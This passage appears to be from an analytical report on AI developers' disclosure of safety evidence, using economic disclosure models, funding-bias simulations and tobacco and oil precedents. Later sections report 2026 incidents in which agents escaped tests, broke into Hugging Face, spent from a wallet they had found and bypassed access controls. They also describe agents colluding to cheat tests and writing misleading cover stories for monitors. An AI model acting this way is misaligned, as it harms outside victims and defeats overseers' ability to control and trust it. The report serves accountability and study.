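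Applied to the coding agent, the calculation needs only two numbers. Call the agent dangerous if it conceals broken instructions more often than some agreed rate. Before hearing anything, outsiders put the probability of danger at 0.2, and they think there is a 0.7 chance that the developer ran a reliable test. The developer publishes a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one. A dangerous agent then always produces silence, because the developer either skipped the test or hid the result. A safe agent produces silence only if the developer skipped the test, which has a probability of 0.3. By Bayes' rule,

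$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.2}{0.44} \approx 0.45.$$

A developer's silence more than doubles the probability that its agent is dangerous, but the agent is still more likely to be safe than not. Out of 100 developers in this position, 44 would stay silent. Thirty of them never ran the test, and six of those thirty have a dangerous agent without knowing it. The other fourteen found the danger and hid it. Outsiders cannot tell the 44 apart, so they overestimate the risk from the untested agents and greatly underestimate the risk from the fourteen whose developers hid the result.

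The answer depends heavily on how likely outsiders think it is that the developer ran the test:

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Probability of danger after silence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.7 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 71% |
| 0.99 | 96% |
| 1 | 100% |

Knowing whether a test happened is therefore useful even if the company won't reveal the result. An earlier system card that reported the same test would be good evidence, and so would an employee's account. If a developer had to publish a list of its tests, even without the results, unravelling would start again for every test on the list.

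Real results are usually scores rather than a simple pass or fail. Smith's lecture gives the general condition for the score $T$ below which a company stays silent:

$$T = \frac{p\mu + (1-p)F(T)\,\mathbb{E}[x \mid x < T]}{p + (1-p)F(T)}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the company has no result, $\mu$ is the average score across all companies, and $F(T)$ is the share of scores below $T$. The right-hand side is the average score of all silent companies, including those with no result to publish. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and there is a 0.7 chance that the company ran the test, it hides any score below about 35. If that chance rises to 0.9, it hides only scores below about 24. When outsiders strongly suspect that a company has a result, it has to publish even some fairly poor scores, because staying silent would make it look worse.

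Smith thinks this model fits cases such as drug trials, where verifiable results arrive at times that outsiders can't predict. AI safety tests are similar because developers run many of them and outsiders don't know the schedule. The model's main weakness is its assumption that companies never publish results below the threshold. Managers announce bad news more often than such models can explain, and Smith suggests that they want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit. AI developers also publish bad results, as Anthropic did with its blackmail test. In the example, if a developer published half of its bad results, its silence would raise the probability of danger to 35 percent instead of 45.

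An assessor also rarely has a good estimate of the 0.7. If the assessor can only place it between 0.3 and 0.9, the probability of danger given the company's silence is anywhere from 26 to 71 percent, a range too wide to help a regulator much.

### How a duty to disclose can stop the test

The obvious remedy, making companies publish whatever they find, changes what they choose to investigate. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It is worth 100 to customers if it is safe and 40 if it isn't, and a conclusive safety test costs 5.

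If the company must disclose its results, a tested product sells for 100 half the time and 40 the other half, an average of 70. The test costs 5, which leaves 65. An untested product also sells for 70, because customers know the company would have had to publish any result. The company earns 5 more on average by not testing, so it doesn't test.

Under a voluntary rule, the company may stay silent. If customers expect companies to test, they take silence as a sign of danger and pay only 40. Testing still yields 65, but not testing now yields 40, so the company tests. It publishes good results and hides bad ones, which customers can infer from its silence. In this example, customers learn the result under the voluntary rule but learn nothing under a duty to disclose, because the company then doesn't test.

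The company earns 70 when it has a duty to disclose and 65 when it doesn't. A developer might therefore welcome a disclosure law that let it stay ignorant without arousing suspicion.

Customers' expectations can matter even more when the test is expensive, because they can be self-fulfilling. If the test cost 20 and customers believed that nobody tested, they would pay 70 for a product with no reported result. A company that tested would average 65 after costs, which is less than 70, so it wouldn't test. If customers believed that everyone tested, they would pay 40 for such a product, and a company would test because it would then average 50 after costs.

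Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse a fuller model in which customers differ in how much they want the product and companies differ in how much a test costs them. A company that must publish its result can still gain from testing, because it can adjust its price to the result. Some companies therefore test under mandatory disclosure, but fewer than under voluntary disclosure. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can avoid the full penalty for a bad result by staying silent. It also has more to lose by not testing, because customers suspect that a company with no published result is hiding a bad one.

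Which rule is better for society depends on what people do with the results. In the numerical example, the test only moves money between the company and its customers, since everybody buys the product anyway. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes such mere foreknowledge from information that can raise a product's value. He concludes that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information, and he favours mandatory disclosure for sellers. Polinsky and Shavell find that either rule can be better. Mandatory disclosure helps customers avoid products with bad results, but voluntary disclosure leads to more testing, and so to more good results that help customers choose. They could not find a simple condition for when each rule is better.

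The deterrent effect can disappear if a company can fix the dangers it finds. If the test shows how to make an unsafe product safe for 20, testing yields 100 half the time and 80 the other half, which averages 85 after the cost of the test. That is more than the 70 from not testing, even if the company must publish everything. A duty to disclose is therefore most likely to discourage testing for dangers that nobody knows how to fix. Concealment by an AI agent may still be such a danger, at least in part.

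Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI developers. Customers in the model bear the harm themselves, so they pay less for a risky product. If the coding agent breaks into somebody else's server, the victim may not be a customer, and publishing a good result on that risk may not bring in many subscriptions. In that case the company loses few sales by staying silent, and the voluntary rule gives it much less reason to test. Developers also run many tests to improve their models, so a duty to publish wouldn't stop them from measuring whether the agent's code works, but it might stop them from making a count that only critics would use.

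The basic model also assumes that companies start out knowing no more than their customers, but a developer's staff have usually seen the agent at work and have their suspicions. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome when owners know more than buyers before they investigate. Polinsky and Shavell add in a note that, in that case, customers would think worse of a company that chose not to investigate. That seems right for the manager who guessed what a count would show and cancelled it.

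Enforcement is also difficult because the state has to find out whether the company holds a result. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the state can compel testimony and documents, which a private auditor can't. Harsher penalties don't always help. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must compensate buyers for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when damages are higher or when it is more likely to be caught. The likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's asset. This matters less for an AI company if its fines go to the state, because the fines wouldn't make its product more attractive to customers.

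Strict liability can also change the result, because it makes a company pay for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then don't need the test results to protect themselves financially, and in Polinsky and Shavell's basic model the two disclosure rules become equivalent. The company still wants to know the risk so that it can set its price. But this result depends on victims being able to show what caused their loss, which is hard when the agent has concealed the cause.

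### What a duty to test changes

If the law also requires the test, the company can no longer avoid a bad result by not running it. Polinsky and Shavell say that a duty to disclose would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate what companies find out. In the numerical example, a duty to test works even without a duty to publish, so long as customers know that every company has complied. The chance that the company ran the test is then 1, so customers can infer from its silence that the test found danger. Adding a duty to publish helps people who don't draw that inference, and it shows them how bad the result was.

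The weak point is the word "perfectly". Polinsky and Shavell give examples of American rules that require very specific tests. Bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a certain flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

Writing a rule to detect concealment by coding agents would be harder than writing the bicycle rule. A mandatory test might use short tasks, while the concealment appears in long ones, and a developer could train the agent until it passed. The regulator would need to revise the test often and would usually know less about the agent than the company does. A duty to test may still be worth having, but it would produce evidence only about what the regulator thought to test.

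Economists built these models for ordinary products. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation of AI companies and the people who test their systems. The paper outlines how the simulation could include a regulator that forces companies to reveal internal test results, or one that later checks whether a company kept a safety promise and penalises it if not. It reports no results for either case.

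### Publishing the best of many results

A company can mislead people while publishing a genuine result. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time to look at only $k$ of the salesman's $N$ observations. The salesman shows the $k$ best, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The buyer can correct for the salesman's selection in this way because $N$ is common knowledge. Milgrom suggested studying the case where nobody can verify $N$ but did not explore it. Outsiders usually face that case with an AI developer.

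Take $N$ variants of a model that are all equally good. Their test scores differ only by luck, and the luck follows a normal distribution. The chance that every score is below $x$ standard deviations from the mean is $\Phi(x)^N$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ its density. The expected top score, in standard deviations above the mean, is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx.$$

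This comes to about 0.56 for two variants, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.5 for a hundred. Most of the gain comes from the first few variants.

Suppose each variant of a model can solve half of all coding tasks, and the test has 400 tasks. The standard deviation of a variant's score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/400}$, or 2.5 percentage points. The best of ten variants will score about 54 percent and the best of 27 about 55, although the true rate for each is 50. A developer that entered 27 private variants in a public ranking and published only the winner would gain about 5 points without falsifying anything. A test with 10,000 tasks would cut the standard deviation to half a point and the gain from 27 variants to about one point.

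Safety results work the same way, except that the company looks for the lowest number. If each variant conceals a mistake in 5 percent of tasks, the lowest of 27 results on a 400-task test will be roughly 3 percent. A team could also get 27 results from one model by testing it with 27 versions of the instructions, then report the version it thinks is most realistic, which may happen to be the one with the lowest figure.

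Developers save many versions of a model during training, enough for this to matter. But variants of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together, and the advantage is smaller than the formula gives. Some variants are also really better than others, so choosing the top scorer is a sensible way to pick a product, though its score will still be somewhat too high on average. The company can remove the bias by testing the winner once more on fresh tasks and publishing that score whatever it is. It could also publish $N$ so that readers can adjust for the bias themselves.

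### Funding researchers who already agree

Outside research would be a check on all this if it were independent of industry funding. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that industry money can bias a whole field without corrupting any individual researcher. It is enough that researchers use different methods, the field rewards productive people, and industry chooses whom to fund.

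Their historical case is a group of heart drugs. Irregular heartbeats come before most heart attacks, so it seemed plausible that suppressing them with drugs would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were enthusiasts who measured whether the irregular heartbeats stopped, which took days or weeks instead of years. Drug companies funded the enthusiasts. When Winkle found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views before and after he received funding. He and others like him published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government panels, and their method became standard. A large randomised trial, reported in 1989, then showed that the drugs, which had caused tens of thousands of deaths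 and perhaps hundreds of thousands, sharply raised the risk of death.

Industry-funded researchers might be biased without knowing it, so Holman and Bruner simulated a community in which funding cannot affect anyone's judgement. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. Patients get better 45 percent of the time with the drug and 50 percent of the time without it. Each researcher's method has its own error, so some honestly measure the drug as better than it is. Every round they run trials, share the data and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone in the field. The more productive a researcher is, the more likely the newcomer is to copy them.

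Industry then pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than 3 percentage points. If a researcher who runs 75 trials a round, like everyone else, receives money for another 100, her chance of passing her method on to a given newcomer rises from about 5 percent to about 11 percent. In the simulations, even a small amount of funding substantially lowered the chance that the community settled on the right answer, and larger amounts lowered it further. When all the researchers used the same method, funding had no such effect, because industry could not favor one method over another.

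A neutral public funder can add to the damage by rewarding the most productive researchers, because it will then reward those whom industry has already made productive. Holman and Bruner therefore also consider a funder that ignores industry-funded trials when it judges applicants.

All three conditions seem to hold for research on AI safety. People who study concealment disagree about whether to build artificial tasks, read logs or examine a model's internals, and these methods can give very different answers. Universities and conferences reward people who publish a lot. Developers can offer money, computing power and early access to models. Early access is hard to get anywhere else, which could make developers' influence stronger than a drug company's.

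But a developer would also have to favour methods that make its models look safe, and the simulation assumes that the funder does this. Some developers may prefer methods that find faults, since knowing about faults helps their engineers. AI companies are rivals, and governments and foundations fund some of the same work. To find out whether industrial selection is happening, someone would need to compare the methods of researchers whom companies funded with those of researchers they turned down. Checking whether the funded researchers are honest wouldn't settle it, because selection occurs in the simulation even though every researcher is honest.

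### Sharing only the convenient results

A company may not need to influence researchers if it can influence what policymakers hear about their work. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the tobacco industry's practice of promoting independent studies that suited it. It is hard to tell from the historical record how much difference this made, because doctors and legislators smoked too and might have acted slowly anyway. In a simulation, modellers can remove the industry and see what changes.

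The scientists in the model compare two actions, A and B. A succeeds half the time. B succeeds slightly more often, but the scientists don't know that yet. They test B, share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs. Policymakers start out sceptical of B. They hear from some of the scientists and also from a propagandist, who passes on accurate results from sound studies, but only those that favour A.

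Under many settings the scientists converge on the truth while the policymakers become nearly certain of the opposite. If B succeeds 55 percent of the time and each study has ten trials, about 26 percent of studies will show fewer than five successes by chance. Consider a policymaker who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that B is better. The alternative, in this model, is that B succeeds only 45 percent of the time. One study with four successes and six failures multiplies the odds in favour of B by

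$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{4-6} \approx 0.67,$$

which lowers the 25 percent to 18. Five such studies in a row lower it to about 4 percent. With 1,000 trials in each study, fewer than one study in a thousand would point the wrong way, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to pass on.

Policymakers do better if they listen to more scientists or if B is clearly better than A. But if they listen to a fixed number of scientists, enlarging the field often makes things worse, because it gives the propagandist more misleading studies to choose from. A long scientific debate can also hurt. Weatherall and colleagues describe the policymakers' belief as a tug of war,

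$$B_{t+1} = Y_P \times Y_S \times B_t,$$

where $B_t$ is the average belief in the truth at round $t$, the propagandist's effect $Y_P$ is below 1 and the scientists' effect $Y_S$ is above 1. If the product of the two effects is below 1, every extra round of debate takes policymakers further from the truth.

In a second version, the propagandist runs studies and publishes only the convenient ones. This works best when each study is as small as possible. With money for 1,000 trials, a propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish the roughly 450 in which B failed. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B, making it useless to the propagandist. Well-meaning journalists can do similar damage. When a journalist in the model reported one result for each side every round, policymakers were slower to accept the truth.

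The policymakers in these simulations are much more trusting than the customers in the disclosure models. They take each result at face value and don't consider why someone chose to show it to them. They may also count the same study twice, once when its author reports it and once when the propagandist does. When Weatherall and colleagues ruled out double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the results were similar. Real regulators are probably somewhere in between. They know that a developer has an interest in its own results, but not how many results it left out, so they can't correct exactly for the omissions.

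The assumption of many small, noisy studies fits some AI research well. A team can run dozens of tests with a few hundred tasks each, and slightly different instructions can change the answer. But AI tests, unlike trials on patients, are often cheap enough to repeat thousands of times, so a regulator who insisted on large tests would leave a propagandist few misleading results to select. Some effects are also too large to be explained by chance. Nobody could make the 84 percent blackmail rate in Anthropic's test disappear by choosing among repeated runs, though choosing a different scenario might.

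The model is probably too optimistic about independent science. Its scientists can always run their own trials, and they usually reach the truth in the end. Outside researchers can't independently test how the coding agent behaves in real use, because the developer holds the logs. If those researchers get results only from the developer, policymakers can't protect themselves by listening to more scientists.

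## Internal documents, insider accounts and incident reports

The economists' models show when a company would gain from hiding a result or from never looking for one. To find out whether a particular company did either, someone needs its internal records or testimony from people who worked there.

An internal memo is better evidence of intent than anything an outsider can infer from published work. It shows what somebody knew on a given date, and the writer usually expected only colleagues to read it. Testimony from former employees is weaker because they may misremember, may have seen only their own team's work, or may have left angry. But they can sometimes explain why a study stopped, which internal documents often don't record.

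Internal documents and insider accounts usually come out late and incomplete. A court can make a company hand over documents only after somebody has sued it. Employees who want to keep their jobs rarely speak under their own names, and those who leave may have promised to keep quiet. In 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. The practice went back to at least 2019 and became public because one employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign.

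Some documents never get written because they could be used in court. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes advice from the legal website FindLaw that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may later help an opposing lawyer win over a jury. Companies have lost cases this way, and the paper cites *Grimshaw v. Ford* as an example. The absence of a damning memo is therefore poor evidence of innocence, and the companies whose intentions historians can document best may simply be the ones whose staff wrote carelessly.

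### What the tobacco and oil files revealed

By the mid-1950s scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, compares what cigarette companies knew at the time with what they said. Their own research confirmed the danger. One executive described their strategy as "Doubt is our product," and the companies paid for public statements that stressed how uncertain the danger was.

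The first regulation, in 1966, required each packet to carry a single line saying that smoking may be hazardous to health. The companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning. They also fought a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones.

Lawsuits eventually forced the tobacco companies to hand over their files, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. In 1998, more than forty years after the Cancer Society's study, the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general. Their payments over the next 25 years came to an estimated $200 to $240 billion.

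The oil industry's record allows an even closer comparison of private knowledge and public statements. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet, *Two Energy Futures*, that played down climate risks and misrepresented what prominent scientists thought. Six months earlier, the Stanford engineer John Laurmann had told the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

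The California report concludes that companies should have to share their internal risk assessments and that outsiders must be able to verify them, because tobacco companies distorted public understanding even of published evidence. It also argues that openness would protect careful developers in court. But it expressly does not assume that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. Many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, and the report leaves open whether they will follow through.

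The tobacco and oil cases show that companies can hide a danger for decades, but not how often they do. Historians know so much about these industries because they ended up in court. Other industries may have had the same opportunities to deceive people and not taken them, but nobody has had reason to open their files.

### Who gains from waiting for evidence

Casper and his co-authors argue that if regulators must wait for strong evidence, AI companies that control the evidence about their products gain considerable control over when regulation starts. Their first example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened its users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers therefore couldn't learn from the episode, and a policymaker who asked for proof of what had gone wrong would have had little to examine.

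Secrecy is only one of the biases they describe. Some harms are much easier to measure than others. For example, testing whether a model insults a group of people is fairly easy, but noticing that it associates them with worse jobs is harder. Accidents without precedent leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes made engineers more willing to neglect warnings.

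The paper's solution depends on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. *Process* regulation limits how they do it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban. But they argue that weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports would produce the missing evidence.

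Acting on thin evidence also has drawbacks. The California report quotes the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in what AI can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody has past data to check estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence against. If they are right, a government that bans something based on such an estimate can't know whether it has made anyone safer.

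This objection is strong against bans but much weaker against record-keeping. Still, Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible. As the disclosure models showed, a company that must publish whatever it finds may decide not to look. The paper's proposals partly address this problem by also making risk assessments compulsory. Casper and colleagues argue that these rules would lead to stricter ones only if the new information persuaded policymakers, but that possibility would give a company's lawyers a strong reason to keep the assessments vague.

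The paper is less convincing when it treats calls for evidence as a sign of bad faith, because some people who ask for more evidence really do want it. It invites readers to guess which of three quotations came from the debate on AI and which from the debates on tobacco and climate change. The quotations sound alike, but someone who was honestly unsure would write much the same thing. Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, because five of its seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. The article should have disclosed those ties, but it also called for incident reporting and a registry. Its authors included Alondra Nelson, who accuses AI companies of manufacturing ignorance, and its first author, Rishi Bommasani, later became a lead writer of the California report.

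### Limits on publication at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

No court has yet opened an AI developer's files on the scale of the tobacco archive. Most of what outsiders know about decisions inside these companies comes from journalists and the employees who talk to them.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. The Financial Times spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind defended the changes, saying it remained committed to advancing research while balancing its strategic and competitive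 interests.

The tighter rules are fairly well established because DeepMind defended them, but the reasons for particular decisions are still allegations. Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make its Gemini model look worse than rival models. These motives are very different. Delaying a paper on how to train a better model protects a trade secret without giving readers a false idea of how safe or capable Gemini is, whereas publishing only the comparisons Gemini wins misleads them.

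Former researchers also said DeepMind had held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Simple self-interest doesn't explain this, because a company would normally be glad to publish a rival's faults. Perhaps DeepMind wanted to avoid a fight, or thought the details would help attackers. If every developer kept quiet about its rivals' flaws as well as its own, the public would no longer hear from one of the few groups with the skill and computing power to find them.

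At OpenAI, the complaints concern research on jobs and the economy. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises a December 2025 WIRED report about Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the company that September. According to WIRED's sources, Cunningham's farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. At least one other member of his team had also left. Unnamed insiders said the company had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses and preferred favourable findings, such as one that its tools save users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

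WIRED saw the reply from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon told staff that hard subjects were not off limits, but that a company putting AI into the world must "take agency for the outcomes". Cunningham's supporters could read this as an instruction to produce helpful findings, while others could read it as a request to propose solutions along with problems. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

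The denial and the complaint could both be true, since a team can grow while its managers steer it away from awkward questions. A draft with an unwelcome result and a record of who stopped it would settle the matter, but none of these accounts includes such evidence. Miles Brundage's complaint carries somewhat more weight because he made it openly. He had led policy research at OpenAI, and when he left in October 2024 he said that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered.

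Companies can also cut research short without censoring anyone. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August of that year. It also reported that the company was disbanding Brundage's team, which worked on readiness for artificial general intelligence, and moving its members elsewhere. Sources told the magazine that staff had nine days to safety-test GPT-4o before launch. If that is right, the schedule would have ruled out a three-week test without any manager forbidding it.

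### What employees say about unreleased models

Outsiders know least about the models that developers have built but not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

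Some of this is public knowledge. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. The companies clearly have models much more capable than the ones they sell.

The only support for the safety claims is what the sources said. The sources told Mills that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Test results could confirm these claims, but the article doesn't include any. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news report, but their views don't show what most staff think, and staff who are alarmed have more reason to call a journalist. The sources' fear that executives will put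 profit first is a prediction about other people's choices.

OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed part of one model's training to improve security. Neither company disputed the central claim. Anthropic's head of alignment had written publicly in September that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

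Executives and worried employees therefore say similar things in public and in private, which was not true of the tobacco companies. But outsiders don't know which tests the models failed, how often they failed them, or what the companies did next.

### Agents that got out of their tests

In 2026 several AI agents broke out of their developers' training or testing environments and reached other people's computers. These incidents are a good test of developers' disclosures because outsiders sometimes have records of the same events.

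The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents running on OpenAI models escaped during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hammersley's *Frontier models, transparency and trust* quotes Hugging Face's published technical timeline, which describes "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure". OpenAI says it treated the breach as a security incident and disclosed it the next day, but it is unclear whether that means the day after the attack or the day after OpenAI understood what had happened.

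METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, then investigated from outside. It traced how the agents set up a message board on the 8th of the month, used it to collaborate on ways to cheat in their test, and began the attack on Hugging Face on the 11th. This is far more than outsiders usually learn. But the investigation was limited to seven specific questions, its answers are preliminary, and OpenAI removed some figures to protect its intellectual property.

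OpenAI handled an earlier episode very differently, telling the public nothing about it. Starting on 24 May, its agents left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German programmers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents used the posts to share ways of escaping their restrictions and answers to timed web-search tasks. On 4 September a group of independent researchers, the Nightingale Collective, published an account after rebuilding the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

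That history also contains evidence of what the company knew. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), visitors from OpenAI's San Francisco network, browsing as a person would, first appeared on 21 June. The agents stopped editing the next day. So someone at OpenAI probably found the posts about eleven weeks before the public heard of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known for weeks and kept quiet.

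OpenAI's explanation was that it had filed the episode under research. It had usually treated misalignment, in which a model does things its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted, as a scientific question to discuss in system cards, and it had already described similar behaviour by its internal coding agents. This is a plausible account of how a large organisation loses track of a problem, but it is also convenient, because research findings can wait for the next publication, while a security incident triggers a procedure for telling people. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly either.

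### Nineteen published cases

OpenAI promised a disclosure framework the day after the Nightingale report, and eleven days later it disclosed six more incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes these as the first reports under the new framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a process for reporting safety problems internally. By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases.

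*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, after questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. The automated grader that scored its work did not consistently flag this. On 26 June another model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

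Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. It learned of the wallet payment in September, so it could not have been hiding the payment before then. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all traffic from evaluations and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, which implies that it had not monitored all of it before. None of the published accounts suggests that anyone chose not to look. As far as outsiders can tell, the company had let its agents do more than it could track.

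Some of the victims had to wait as well. In early September, SiliconANGLE reported, OpenAI was still notifying parties whom its models had affected less seriously. Judging such delays fairly requires knowing when OpenAI learned of each case, because it could have withheld the information for months or failed to detect the problem sooner. Outsiders can't always ask the victims, either. OpenAI did not name the government website that held the hospital data, and it did not immediately answer when Forlini asked which one it was.

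There are signs that disclosure is getting faster. The most recent of the 19 cases, in which a grading model tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation, happened on 6 October and appeared on the page within ten days.

### What outsiders could have found

*Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science* by the computer security researcher Thorsten Holz, discusses the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Holz credits the companies with reporting that their research models had compromised other organisations' systems, but argues that nobody outside the companies had any way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

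This is slightly too strong about discovery, because Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and volunteers found the wiki. Others kept searching, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that one group traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. But most of these finds were small, and much of the activity was unconfirmed. The volunteers could read what the agents had posted but mostly couldn't tell which company was running them. They would probably miss an agent that leaves no public trace or breaks into an organisation with poor records.

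Holz's argument is stronger on reproduction and verification. Nobody can repeat an experiment on a model they can't use. To explain why an agent acted as it did, an investigator needs its activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it had, and the developer holds most of these. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that earlier training rewarded OpenAI's agents for successful cheating, because the scoring program gave them credit whenever it missed a cheat. The hypothesis is reasonable, but OpenAI has the training records that could confirm it.

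Published incidents also can't show how common such behaviour is. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone. These cases show that agents sometimes conceal what they have done, but the proportion can't be generalised to all misbehaviour, let alone to ordinary use, because people are more likely to document dramatic cases.

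OpenAI's list has the same problem. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That figure isn't directly comparable with 19, because it covers more than one company and may include many trivial or duplicate alerts. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more disclosures would follow and that none would be as severe as those already public, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*. Outsiders can't check this because they can't see the undisclosed cases.

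These disclosures are hard to explain as simple concealment. OpenAI published the wallet payment, which outsiders might never have found, whereas cigarette companies did not publish their worst internal findings. OpenAI did so only after a victim and a group of volunteers had drawn attention to its agents, so outside pressure probably mattered, but it disclosed more than those discoveries forced it to. It is still unclear whether the 19 cases are a fair sample. OpenAI could help answer that without releasing any logs, by publishing how many incidents it has reviewed, how serious they were, and how it decided which ones to describe.

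## Counts of published research: what is studied and what is not

Researchers count published papers to measure how much research exists on a topic across a whole field. Insiders can't provide that information, though they can describe a study that a manager stopped. Researchers sort the papers by topic and compare the share that each group of organisations publishes on each one. For example, if 50 of 1,000 university papers were about misinformation, companies with 400 papers would need 20 on the subject to match that share. If they had only 5, the gap would be 15 papers.

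Researchers can count published papers without leaked documents, and others can repeat the count. But a comparison of two groups' counts shows only which topics one group studies less than the other, so it misses any that both neglect.

### Five companies and six universities

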